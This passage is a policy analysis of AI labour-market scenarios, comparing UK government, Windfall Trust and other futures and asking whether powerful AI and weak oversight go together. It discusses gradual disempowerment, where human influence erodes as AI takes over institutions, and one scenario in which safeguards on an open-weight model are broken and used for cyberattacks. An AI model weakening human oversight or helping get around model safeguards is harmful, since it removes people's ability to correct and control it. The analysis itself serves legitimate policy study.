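An invented example shows how a consistency check can decide a policy question. Suppose that planners choose four factors:

- Capability is high if AI can do most of the work of a person employed remotely, and otherwise low.
- Diffusion is fast if most firms hand whole tasks to AI within three years, and otherwise slow.
- Oversight of economic use is strong if government regulates how firms replace staff and spreads the gains, and otherwise weak.
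- Ownership is concentrated if a few companies control the leading systems, and otherwise spread.

There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. The planners first rule out the four that pair low capability with fast diffusion, arguing that firms will not hand whole tasks to AI that cannot do them. This leaves 12. They then rule out strong oversight with fast diffusion, arguing that firms need time to comply with rules. Four combinations contain that pair, but two of them have low capability and were already removed, so 10 remain.

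Each cell in the table stands for two combinations, one with concentrated ownership and one with spread ownership.

| | Strong oversight | Weak oversight |
|---|---|---|
| High capability, fast diffusion | Removed by the second check | Kept |
| High capability, slow diffusion | Kept | Kept |
| Low capability, fast diffusion | Removed by the first check | Removed by the first check |
| Low capability, slow diffusion | Kept | Kept |

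The second check has removed the well-governed boom, in which powerful AI spreads quickly and the public shares in the gains. That may be the future the government is aiming for. In the remaining ten scenarios, oversight is strong only where AI spreads slowly. Officials who use them could easily conclude that regulation holds back growth, although the planners assumed this at the start.

Oversight does not necessarily slow the adoption of AI. Some forms, such as wage insurance or a tax on profits, take effect after firms have adopted AI and need not delay them much. Rules can even speed adoption by making people trust a product. Air travel, for example, grew enormously under strict safety regulation. The Government Office for Science likewise expects people and businesses to use AI more if they consider it secure.

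Even the first check is less reliable than it looks, because it depends on where the planners set the threshold for fast diffusion. Open Frontier has the lowest score for capability but a middling one for adoption, since cheap open-weight models make AI easy to install. That middling score may or may not count as fast diffusion.

In Ritchey's terms, the planners presented the second exclusion as empirical, but it had the effect of a normative one. They could guard against this by publishing each rejected pair with the reason for rejecting it. They could also keep any combination that is rejected only because it seems unlikely, since scenarios are supposed to cover unlikely futures. Above all, they should ask whether somebody is trying to bring about a rejected combination. If so, the argument about whether it is possible belongs in the policy debate, where its supporters can answer.

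### Governance as an axis, a background or a response

Making oversight an axis allows planners to hold capability constant and compare strong oversight with weak, which shows directly what oversight contributes. The UK health department took a similar approach when it adapted the national scenarios. According to the Government Office for Science, the department took high capability as given because the strategic question for health and care was how the UK would deploy, govern and benefit from advanced AI. It then redefined the security axis as whether governance could manage risk without harming competitiveness.

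A single axis from weak to strong governance cannot represent a country that licenses every frontier model but ignores workplace automation. Planners can use separate axes for the release of models and their economic use, but this would double the number of combinations from 16 to 32. They must also state which rules "strong" includes. Otherwise, an official using a scenario to test wage insurance cannot tell whether the scenario already includes it.

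The UK scenario sets hold British policy fixed, which gives every department the same starting point and means the planners don't have to guess at future politics. But GO-Science itself calls it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030, and the worse a scenario gets, the less plausible this becomes. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches the level of a recession and AI is the decisive political issue, yet no new British policy follows. Almost any measure will look good compared with inaction, so a fairer test would also compare it with what ministers would probably do anyway. Some policies would also change the scenario. A tax on replacing staff with AI, for example, would slow adoption, so officials would have to lower the scenario's adoption score before judging the tax.

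Scenario writers can also include governance as a response to events in the story. In one ending from the Centre for Future Generations, a research collective breaks the safeguards on a powerful open-weight model, hackers use the uncensored versions for a wave of cyberattacks, and the United States, the EU and China hurriedly ban the publication of large models. This approach is closer to how governments behave, and it shows the harm of acting late. But the writers decide when governments act and how well, so if the story ends badly, readers cannot separate the effect of the technology from the effect of the response. Readers also cannot properly test a ban on open models against a story that already contains one.

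How a scenario should treat a policy depends on who controls it. Planners should leave out the policy they are testing, vary the important decisions that others will make, and let existing law operate as it normally would. If the UK Treasury were testing wage insurance, its scenarios would all leave that policy out. American licensing of frontier models would be strict in some scenarios and absent in others. Redundancy law would apply in all of them, and spending on existing unemployment benefits would rise as people lost their jobs. A research group advising several governments controls none of their policies, and its readers disagree about how much oversight the economy needs, so it has good reason to make oversight of economic use an axis.

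## Scenarios with powerful AI and little oversight of its economic use

The Windfall Trust, which works on how societies could share the gains from AI, came close to isolating the effect of policy in four scenarios for a 2025 workshop. The economist Tom Cunningham summarised them in notes that September. One scenario follows an incremental path, and the other three assume highly capable AI. Of those three, "the runaway economy" has no regulation, another adds job protection, and the last adds redistribution.

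In a hypothetical accountancy firm of 100 people, AI can now do the work of 60, and what happens to them depends on the policy. In the runaway economy, the firm can dismiss all 60 and its owners can keep the savings. Under job protection, it has to keep most of them for some years. They go on earning, but clients pay more than they need to, and firms in countries without such rules can undercut it, so this policy is hardest to sustain where services are easy to trade. Under redistribution, the firm can dismiss the 60, who then receive a state income funded by a tax. The owners may try to avoid that tax by moving profits abroad, so redistribution is hardest to sustain where profits are easy to move.

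The four scenarios only partly isolate the effects of policy. The workshop used four of the eight possible combinations of two capability levels and two policies, each present or absent. None combines job protection with redistribution, so participants could not see whether a country with generous redistribution would still need to protect jobs. The results also depend on how well the scenario writers expect each policy to work, and a labour economist might write a different ending for job protection.

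### Two British futures with equally capable AI

The UK's Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios also share a level of AI capability, which the Government Office for Science describes in almost the same words for each. In both, AI agents complete projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer, maintain working relationships by email and can do most of what a remote worker does. The timing differs slightly between the two scenarios, with AI reaching this level in 2029 in Transformation Economy, where large, sudden workforce changes follow.

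The economies in these scenarios have little in common. In Augmented Growth, economic growth returns to the rates of the early 2000s and unemployment stays stable. People whose jobs involve AI become more productive and earn more, and their extra spending creates work in trades that AI barely affects, such as hospitality and construction. But some lower-skilled jobs become more demanding and less rewarding, and many workers can no longer do their jobs properly when the AI fails.

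In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels. The scenario gives no figure, but for comparison, British unemployment peaked at about 8.5 per cent after the 2008 financial crisis and at nearly 12 per cent in 1984. In the scenario, only half of the people AI replaces find new jobs, many of them on lower pay. Companies almost stop recruiting beginners, while experts remain in demand.

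Transformation Economy scores 4 out of 5 for security and its AI systems generally do what their operators intend, so unsafe AI is not the reason. The table lists the more important differences.

| Difference | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Mainly a matter of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Several US companies | Two US companies | Market structure |
| Open-weight models | Have partly caught up | About 18 months behind | Market structure |
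| Computing capacity | Scarce enough to limit automation | Larger and cheaper to use, but short in Britain | Compute |
| People's part in the work | Involved in most tasks | Absent from most cognitive tasks | Law, custom, cost and competition |
| What most firms do with AI | Produce more | Cut staff | Business decisions |
| International relations | Allies share safety standards | Britain depends on the United States | Governance and diplomacy |

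Governance explains less of the contrast than the two titles might suggest. Neither scenario includes new British policy, so the same British law applies at the start of both. The US government has the same influence over the leading AI companies in both, through what the narratives call a range of policy levers. The international standards in Augmented Growth cover the safety of the most capable systems and do not stop employers from replacing their staff.

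Existing law has a different effect in each scenario. In Augmented Growth, legal considerations help keep people involved in most tasks. In Transformation Economy, start-ups built around AI take business from slower organisations, and other firms then accept legal risks to keep up. A law that discourages automation by making it risky may therefore work only while competitors are also cautious.

Compute, the capacity to run AI, matters more. In Augmented Growth, demand for AI outgrows data centres and the electricity grid, so organisations have to ration its use. No government planned this shortage, but it protects jobs. It could end once companies build enough data centres, and the Government Office for Science warns that AI may not keep assisting workers in the long term. In Transformation Economy, more efficient software and larger supplies of energy and compute have made it much cheaper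 to use AI than to employ a person.

In the Transformation Economy scenario, Britain is still short of compute because its energy is expensive and planning rules hold up construction. A worldwide shortage would slow automation, but this one does little to protect British workers because firms can rent capacity in the rest of Europe. As with most shortages limited to one country, the main effect is that revenue from compute goes abroad.

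Good governance explains little of why one scenario turns out better than the other. The comparison is closer to one between scarce AI from several suppliers and cheap AI from two. To learn what oversight could do, an official would need a version of Transformation Economy that keeps the cheap AI and the two suppliers but adds the Windfall Trust's job protection or redistribution.

### From job losses to the public finances

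Transformation Economy describes a chain of events: rapid adoption, job losses, weaker consumer demand, profits that go abroad and falling tax revenue. Readers can examine the assumptions behind each link separately.

A hypothetical British consultancy has sales of £100 million a year. It pays 1,000 staff £60,000 each, has £30 million of other costs and makes a profit of £10 million. If taxes take 35 per cent of wages and 25 per cent of profits, the Treasury receives £23.5 million. The firm then replaces half its staff with AI, for which it pays an American company £10 million a year. Its wage bill falls from £60 million to £30 million, and its profit rises from £10 million to £30 million. The Treasury now receives £18 million, made up of £10.5 million from wages and £7.5 million from profits.

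The effect on the public finances depends on what happens to the 500 people who lost their jobs. If half of them find work at £40,000, as the scenario's re-employment rate suggests, they pay another £3.5 million in tax. If the other 250 each receive £10,000 in benefits, that costs £2.5 million, and the public finances are £4.5 million a year worse off overall. If all 500 had found work at £40,000, the Treasury would have received £25 million, more than before the firm adopted AI. The fiscal problem in this example is therefore caused by people staying out of work, and would not have arisen from lower wages alone.

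Where the gains go depends on ownership. The £10 million fee leaves Britain immediately. If the consultancy has foreign shareholders, another £15 million in extra after-tax profit also leaves. The Government Office for Science expects this leakage to be worst in financial and professional services, which are highly exposed to AI and depend on foreign developers.

If rival consultancies adopt AI as well, competition might force the firm to cut its fees by £20 million. Its profit would return to £10 million and the Treasury would lose a further £5 million in tax on profits, but the firm's clients would have £20 million more to spend or invest. Some of that money would create jobs and tax revenue elsewhere in Britain. How much clients save depends partly on the two AI companies, which could raise their own prices and take the savings for themselves.

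The link between job losses and weak growth is the most disputable. In Transformation Economy, lower spending by the unemployed and the newly low-paid cancels almost all the growth that AI would otherwise bring. A good argument for this is that a family that loses its main wage has to cut its spending quickly, while a shareholder who receives the same money may save it or live abroad.

The UK's Take-Off scenario has more displacement and much faster growth than Transformation Economy. It also assumes that only half of the people replaced find new work, but luxury spending and an investment boom keep the economy growing as fast as it did after the Second World War. AI is more capable in Take-Off, so the two scenarios are not directly comparable. They do show that mass unemployment need not stop growth if the owners of capital spend or invest enough. The Bank of England would also normally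 respond to weak demand by cutting interest rates, but it has no role in Transformation Economy.

The scenario becomes less definite after 2030. Its outlook to 2040 suggests that displaced workers will move into care, hospitality and construction at much lower wages, which may stabilise unemployment. But it also describes unemployment continuing to rise without intervention. Both outcomes are possible, and they call for different policies. Wage supplements would help people who move into worse jobs, while people who cannot find work would need an income that does not depend on having a job.

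Some of the damage would be hard to undo even if ministers acted. Firms that stop hiring beginners run short of experienced staff when the older generation retires, and training replacements takes years. Britain's dependence on American AI could also limit what ministers dare to do, since access to the best systems sometimes depends on political alignment. A tax on the two US developers might raise money but put that access at risk.

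### Big AI and dependence on a few suppliers

Concentrated ownership of AI could cause problems even without mass unemployment. In the Big AI scenario by Özcan and colleagues, agents do complex work in software, finance and drug discovery, but people remain essential because the agents are not perfectly reliable. The main change is that everyone else comes to depend on AI supplied by a few American companies.

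These companies dominate partly because training the best models costs billions and they already control chips, cloud computing, data partnerships and access to customers. Marketplaces for AI agents then attract more users because they already have many, which makes it harder for newcomers to compete. China cannot match the American systems because export restrictions limit its supply of chips.

In the Big AI scenario, government action is one cause of developers' market power. In 2027, crises over deepfakes, which are convincing fake images or recordings, push the United States towards restricting open models. Developers also keep their best systems closed because they worry about liability and face pressure from investors. The restrictions may reduce misuse, but they also remove the alternatives customers could have switched to. The scenario is a clear example of uneven governance because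 the state acts against dangerous uses of AI but does little about the market power that its action strengthens.

As people come to shop, plan and communicate through AI, its suppliers can earn money from businesses that use no AI themselves. For example, if most travellers book through one company's assistant, that company can charge hotels for recommending them. Part of the price of each room then goes to the assistant's owner. Layoff statistics would not record this, because no receptionist has lost a job to AI.

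The scenario has two endings, both set in 2029. In The Agent Economy, tireless digital workers drive growth while labour and ethics are neglected. In Silicon Blackmail, a handful of firms control AI so completely that governments cannot challenge them. Either could follow from the same market, but the remedies are different. Redistribution could help the workers in The Agent Economy. It would be much harder to introduce in Silicon Blackmail because the companies that would pay for it could resist the government, so competition policy would have to come first.

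Suppliers have more power when customers need the best model. The Government Office for Science expects the frontier to stay highly concentrated until 2030, while many less advanced capabilities become cheap and widely available. An accountancy firm that can do its work with last year's AI can change supplier, but a drug company competing to discover a molecule first may not be able to.

Competition can lower the price of AI without helping the people AI replaces or the firms it harms. In the UK's Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete, but firms in technology, finance and professional services still lay off junior staff and some middle managers. In the Centre for Future Generations ending where hackers misuse an open-weight model, small businesses have to pay the makers of closed models for protection.

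### Paper Prosperity and hidden underemployment

In June 2026 the Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* described a scenario called Paper Prosperity, which over 40 specialists in economics, technology and policy had discussed at a workshop at the Peterson Institute for International Economics in Washington. In this scenario, the growth rate has nearly doubled by 2030, but underemployment has risen from 8 to 14 per cent and also affects people with degrees.

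Neither number is extreme. If growth rose from 2 to 4 per cent a year, national income would double in about 18 years instead of 35. The 8 per cent starting point is close to the broadest official US measure of underemployment, which includes the unemployed, people who want a job but have stopped looking, and part-time workers who want full-time work. It was around 14 per cent in early 2013, when the country was still recovering from the financial crisis. In a labour force of roughly 170 million, a rise of six percentage points would affect about 10 million people.

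In Paper Prosperity, unusually, underemployment rises while the economy grows strongly. Underemployment normally rises in a recession, when politicians can see that something is wrong. In this scenario, anyone who looked only at growth would think the economy was doing very well.

According to the Windfall Trust, policymakers predicted that unrest would rise, people would have fewer children and retraining would not be enough. The options under discussion included a universal basic income, sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) and taxes on AI firms. In South Korea, Prime Minister Kim had already proposed linking a basic income to a tax on AI wealth.

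The workshop's predictions deserve some caution. Its participants responded to a future in which growth and underemployment had already risen together, so they could not test whether that combination was likely. The prediction about fertility is especially uncertain because fertility depends on housing, childcare and culture as well as work.

A related exercise makes the hidden part of the problem clearer. The Windfall Trust and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, unions and civil society groups, held a workshop in July 2026 with two scenarios for 2030. The Partnership on AI's *Steering AI’s Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* calls them Slow and Fast:

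- In Slow, AI improves at a decreasing rate and mainly affects knowledge work. Underemployment, contract work and unstable incomes spread, but the headline unemployment figures do not rise enough to prompt a response.
- In Fast, AI improves more quickly than it does now, and robotics advances too. Jobs disappear faster than new ones appear, and the gains go to asset owners before tax and welfare systems can adapt.

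Underemployment can stay hidden in Slow because the unemployment rate doesn't count people who have any job as unemployed. Someone whose employer cuts their week from 40 hours to 15 still counts as employed, and so does a former manager who now delivers parcels. A government that waited for the unemployment rate to rise could miss a large fall in people's incomes.

Layoff figures can exaggerate AI's effect. US employers attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, nearly double the total for all of 2025. The Partnership on AI notes a dispute over whether AI caused these cuts or companies used it as an excuse to correct their overhiring during the pandemic.

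The 46 people at the July workshop came from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations. The Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports that participants in the American discussions gave more support to taxes on AI wealth, stronger collective bargaining, better unemployment insurance and public services that do not depend on having a job. They also favoured training in both scenarios. Participants who discussed the rest of the world tended to see training as useful mainly in Slow, and preferred public investment and social protection in Fast. Their doubt about training in Fast seems reasonable, because training helps workers only if they can find jobs afterwards.

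Many participants worried that their proposals might be too small for the Fast scenario. The Slow and Fast scenarios differ in what AI can do, not in how governments respond, so this worry reflects the participants' own judgement of their proposals. A scenario that included those proposals would have given participants something more definite to criticise.

### Shared outcomes and individual assumptions

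The table compares the scenarios with powerful AI and little oversight of its economic use. The entries for the runaway economy follow from its premise and from the two companion scenarios. The last column lists possible remedies, which are not tested in the other scenarios.

| Scenario | Capability | What is left ungoverned | Who gains | What fails first | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
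| Runaway economy | High | Replacement of workers and sharing of gains | Owners of AI and of firms that use it | Incomes of the workers replaced | Job protection or redistribution |
| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Replacement of staff, market power, profits sent abroad | Two US developers, asset owners, some highly skilled staff | Entry-level and remote jobs, then consumer demand | Income support, taxes that rely less on wages, a stronger British AI industry |
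| Big AI | High, but people still supervise | Market power | A few US companies | Competition between suppliers | Competition policy, open models that keep up |
| Paper Prosperity | High enough to nearly double growth | Sharing of gains | Probably owners of AI and other capital | Full-time work, including for graduates | Basic income, taxes on AI firms, public investment funds |
| Fast | Improves faster than in 2026, with better robots | Speed of job losses, sharing of gains | Asset owners | Jobs, before welfare systems adapt | Taxes on capital, services not tied to employment |

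In all five scenarios, AI is useful enough for firms to want it, and there is no dependable way to share the income it generates. As a result, the people who own AI or use it in their businesses are better placed to gain than the people whose work it does. This outcome is close to an assumption, because a writer who leaves out redistribution and gives workers no other source of bargaining power has already decided most of it. The five scenarios therefore don't provide five independent pieces of evidence for the outcome.

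The scenarios are also not fully independent. The Windfall Trust contributed to three of them, and Fast draws partly on the OECD's work on AI capability. Junior jobs are lost in four of the five UK scenarios, including Slow Burn, where AI is much weaker, so it is sensible for British officials to prepare for that loss. However, the same team of planners wrote all four, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the loss will happen.

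Other outcomes depend on choices that particular authors made:

- Mass unemployment occurs in Transformation Economy and Take-Off because most firms use AI to cut staff. In Augmented Growth, the same AI leads most firms to produce more.
- Weak demand cancels almost all the growth expected from AI in Transformation Economy, whereas the growth rate nearly doubles in Paper Prosperity. The main question is whether spending by owners and investors replaces the spending that workers can no longer afford.
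- Control by two companies is specific to Transformation Economy. Big AI has a slightly larger group, and Open Frontier has layoffs with many competing suppliers.
- Profits leave the country in Transformation Economy because the scenario is about Britain. An American version of the same future would record those profits as income, although American workers might see as little of the money as British ones.
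- Falling tax revenue depends on the tax system and on how many people find new jobs. A country that taxed profits and consumption more heavily, and wages less, would lose less revenue for each job that disappeared.

The scenarios also differ in what breaks first. In Transformation Economy it is jobs, in Big AI it is competition, and in Paper Prosperity it is the quality of work behind good growth figures. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) covers a more severe breakdown. It draws on 26 games in which participants worked through economic disruption caused by AI, during a period when social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might all collapse. Technical control largely holds in Transformation Economy, so a government could lose public support over jobs and incomes while its AI systems were working as intended.

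Human control could still weaken in the UK scenario, though less obviously. Managers keep the final say on strategy but override AI less and less, a process related to what some researchers call gradual disempowerment. This happens in the scenario because the AI works well, so better safety testing would not necessarily prevent it.

The disagreement about growth has the most immediate consequences for policy. If unemployment weakens demand, as in Transformation Economy, giving money to people who have lost their jobs could raise growth as well as reduce hardship, but the government would have to find that money while its revenue was falling. In Paper Prosperity the money exists, but a finance minister has to persuade voters and companies to change the tax system while the growth figures look excellent.

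## Whether powerful AI and weak oversight are likely to go together

Transformation Economy, Paper Prosperity and the runaway economy all combine powerful AI with weak oversight of its economic use. Their authors chose that combination, so the scenarios cannot show how likely it is. Oversight might be weak in 2030 simply because it is weak already. A stronger claim is that capable AI itself weakens oversight, or makes it harder to strengthen. The argument for that claim has four premises:

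1. AI's abilities and use grow faster than governments make law.
2. Firms and states that hold back lose ground to those that do not.
3. Once an economy depends on AI, restricting it costs more.
4. As income and tax revenue shift from labour to capital, workers and voters lose leverage over institutions.

Speed and competition would explain why rules fall behind AI. Rules can catch up later, but dependence and lost leverage might prevent that.

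### Whether law falls behind AI

The EU AI Act took more than three years to pass, as the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* points out, and it still doesn't cover disruption of the labour market. AI's abilities changed much faster. METR's figures imply that the length of software tasks leading models can complete has doubled about every three months since early 2024. At that pace, it would double about 12 times while legislators passed a similar law.

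Some laws go out of date more slowly. A duty to consult staff before redundancies works the same way whichever model replaces them, while a rule that applies only to models above a certain size may be out of date within months. Governments can also move fast in an emergency. On 20 March 2020 Britain announced that it would pay most of the wages of furloughed workers, and employers could claim the money a month later.

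A more basic objection is that people take up AI far more slowly than its abilities improve. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. Companies have to turn new AI methods into products, and customers then have to reorganise their work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of prediction software in decisions about individuals, such as judging who might commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

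Caution is often sensible in such fields. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a clue that came too late to be useful. Regulators enforce this caution in many sectors, and their rules apply whether or not a product contains AI. On this view, AI spreads slowly and much of the law it needs already exists.

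Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study from August 2024 which found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. The share of Americans using AI daily at work rose from 15 to 23 per cent between April and November 2025, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), and the share who never used it at work fell from 58 to 45 per cent. Daily use could still mean a few minutes a day, so these figures do not show how much work AI does.

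The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, co-written by Daniel Kokotajlo, instead expects AI to begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and to become capable enough to overcome the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Greater ability would remove some obstacles, such as unreliable products, and new firms built around AI might take customers from slower ones, but ability alone would not give an AI system a medical licence.

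Existing law often restricts AI least where AI can replace people fastest, which is a bigger weakness in the case for relying on it. Sector regulators mostly check safety, and office software rarely needs their approval.

Narayanan and Kapoor have become more critical of government. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026, they still find that AI is affecting employment slowly, but they describe American policymaking as hampered by decades of accumulated procedures and veto points. Slow adoption helps only if a government uses the extra time. Their view also doesn't justify waiting, because, as a reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, points out, their argument does not extend to laws on harms that AI is already causing, including labour displacement.

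### Whether competition punishes restraint

Suppose two accountancy firms each make £10 million a year. If one replaces staff with AI and the other does not, the first cuts its prices and makes £14 million, while its rival makes £5 million. If both replace staff, lower prices leave each with £8 million. Each firm makes more by automating, whatever the other does, so both automate and earn less than before. Their clients benefit from the lower prices, but the replaced staff are worse off.

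Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) add in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the law favours AI in this competition. Employers of people have to deal with minimum wages, safety standards, social contributions and income tax, while AI systems carry few equivalent costs. In Britain, someone on £40,000 a year costs an employer about £45,250 including National Insurance. A firm would save money by switching to an AI system that did the same work for £43,000, even though that is more than the person's salary.

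Regulation has ended many races of this kind. If a law required both accountancy firms to keep their staff, each would go back to making £10 million, so they might welcome it. Narayanan and Kapoor list American industries in which companies once competed by neglecting safety, including meatpacking, mining and steamboats, until regulators made them bear the cost. They see the same pattern in self-driving cars, where Cruise expanded more aggressively than its competitor Waymo, had a worse safety record and lost its licence, which helped to force it out of the market.

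Liability and insurance can provide some oversight without a new regulator. If an insurer thinks an AI system has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a £100 million claim, it has to charge more than £2 million a year for cover. A firm that halves the risk by having people check the system can expect to save about £1 million a year, and an insurer that cannot estimate the risk may refuse to cover it. In an earlier case, the Hartford Steam Boiler company began inspecting the boilers it insured in the 1860s, about forty years before Massachusetts adopted a boiler code.

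But these examples concern accidents. A worker replaced by a reliable AI system has usually suffered no legal wrong, so insurers have no claim to price. Good liability law could even speed up displacement by making AI safer to rely on. The incentive is also weaker when harm is hard to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that social media companies competed to make their feeds more compelling while regulators were slow to act, partly because researchers could not agree on what harm the feeds had caused. Most economic harm from AI will probably be hard to trace too, since a trainee whom nobody hires may never know why.

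Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that even leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, but President Trump resisted because he feared that China would gain an advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that states are competing to develop models, not to use them carelessly. Accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them. Similarly, countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, and public anger about safety held nuclear power back in many places.

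Their reply is good on safety but weaker on taxes and job protection. A country that taxes AI profits heavily may lose investment to a neighbour, even if its rules prevent every accident. The pressure on governments will also vary. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects the EU's stronger tradition of workers' rights and social security to help it absorb job losses, and criticises scenarios that assume the same path everywhere.

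### Whether dependence makes restriction too costly

A council that automates its benefits office can bring back its caseworkers in the first month. After two years, the caseworkers have left, nobody has trained new ones, and switching off the AI would stop people's payments. Jedlička calls this lock-in, meaning that earlier investments and routines make a choice hard to reverse, even if it was not the best one. He also expects dependence to create a political bloc of AI companies' employees, their suppliers and firms built around AI, who would all have reason to defend the technology.

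However, societies regulate many things because they depend on them. Electricity, water and banking have some of the most detailed rules in the economy. Automated trading was thought to have contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, in which American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The authorities responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers that pause trading, without having to end automated trading. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments rescued the banks because their economies could not function without them, then required the banks to hold more capital.

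Dependence therefore raises the cost of a ban much more than the cost of a rule about how firms use AI, unless the supplier can credibly threaten to leave. An American AI company could stop serving a small country, whereas a water company cannot move its reservoirs abroad. The Centre for Future Generations says that large technology companies have repeatedly threatened to withdraw services from whole regions during negotiations. Such a threat is more convincing against a small market than against the EU, because the supplier would lose fewer sales by leaving.

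### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues use "gradual disempowerment" to mean a loss of human influence that happens through many ordinary decisions, without any AI system seizing power. They observe that economies and states broadly serve people's interests, but are not guaranteed to. People influence these systems explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. The implicit influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever had to do without it.

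States need people in at least three ways that AI could change:

- Money: a government that taxes wages has a reason to keep people healthy, educated and employed. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI to a rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and can afford to pay less attention to its citizens.
- Force: soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. In October 1989 East German security forces let a huge demonstration in Leipzig go ahead, and the regime fell within weeks. Automated surveillance and weapons would not give a government that problem.
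- Administration and law: officials can object, resign or leak documents, and citizens can challenge decisions they understand. If AI drafts and applies rules too complex for people to follow, their legal rights become harder to use.

Workers could lose leverage if the government relied less on taxing their work. Suppose a government raises £1,000 billion a year, of which £700 billion comes from taxes on work. A strike that halves all work for a month costs the government about £29 billion in revenue. If only £200 billion comes from taxes on work, the same strike costs about £8 billion, and AI may keep most services running during the strike. The strikers have as many votes as before, but the government has less reason to settle.

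A society can normally use one institution to correct another. The state breaks up monopolies, voters remove governments and the press exposes abuses by both. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would keep working, because AI could replace people in all of these institutions at about the same time. Power in one area also brings influence in another. For example, an AI company can spend its profits on lobbying for weaker rules, which raise its profits further. A government could limit how much it delegates to AI, but firms and officials would keep finding reasons to delegate a little more, and rival states might not have the same limits.

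Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could eventually become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, which they regard as an existential catastrophe. This would require AI to replace almost everything people contribute. Weak oversight of economic use could set in much earlier, when governments and companies still need most workers but find them easier to ignore. The process need not be fast. As the Substack writer oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a slow transformation can still differ in kind from earlier ones, so evidence of slow adoption does not refute Kulveit and colleagues.

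Some groups have kept political influence without doing much work. British pensioners vote in large numbers, and governments have protected the state pension better than most benefits for people of working age. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one while saving much of the oil revenue in a public fund. The comparison with rentier states therefore depends on which institutions a country has before the money arrives. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that people still run Norway's ministries, courts and police, so its government has lost only one of the three kinds of dependence.

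Jedlička objects that their account includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out almost all organised opposition. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička thinks professionals displaced by AI may organise more effectively than those workers did, and cites Hollywood's writers, who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI.

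His examples show that people resist, but not that resistance produces oversight. Parliament responded to machine-breaking in 1812 by making it punishable by death, and did not set up a factory inspectorate until 1833. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI-assisted security forces to make revolt harder. This is much less plausible in the next few years than in a distant future where states no longer need soldiers.

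### Public hostility and the chance of a backlash

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults in late September. In it, 64 per cent said that AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. Those who said "too quickly" included 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to make protecting workers a high priority. Politicians who wanted stricter rules would therefore have support from voters in both parties.

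There are reasons to doubt that this will lead to strong oversight soon. Opinion was already similar in February, when 63 per cent chose "too quickly" in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), although the two polls offered different answer options. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favoured careful development, but they split over whether the industry itself (28 per cent), state governments (26 per cent) or Congress (24 per cent) should oversee it. AP-NORC found that 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well.

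Public anger may also focus on other effects of AI, such as higher electricity costs, rather than on how employers use it. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports a Politico poll in which 29 per cent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, compared with 21 per cent who named job losses. Support for a local data centre fell from 37 to 23 per cent if it would add $5 a month to energy bills. A campaign against data centres could slow automation by making computing capacity scarce, as in Augmented Growth, but it would not give replaced workers an income.

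A sudden disaster might do more to strengthen oversight than steady unease. The Centre for Future Generations suggests that countries may cooperate on AI only after serious incidents. But laws passed after a shock tend to focus on that shock. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that would have criminalised putting any bomb-making instructions online. Congress eventually passed a narrower version. The American government also restricted encryption software for fear of helping criminals, then dropped most of the restrictions after court rulings and a change of policy.

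An AI-assisted cyberattack would probably lead to tighter control of models, but perhaps no change in employment law. It could even draw officials away from slower-moving problems. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that repeated crises use up the money and experts a government needs for prevention. The idea is plausible, but his simulations mostly reproduce his assumptions. A backlash against dangerous AI could therefore make governance more uneven.

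### Governance as a condition and governance as a response

Much of the dispute is over whether to treat governance as independent of events or as a response to them, a choice scenario writers also face. If planners fix governance at "weak" and let AI improve, powerful AI and weak oversight will go together because the scenario assumes it. If governance responds to events, AI's effects change how strong oversight becomes.

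A simple equation can represent governance as a response:

change in oversight = a × visible harm − b × dependence

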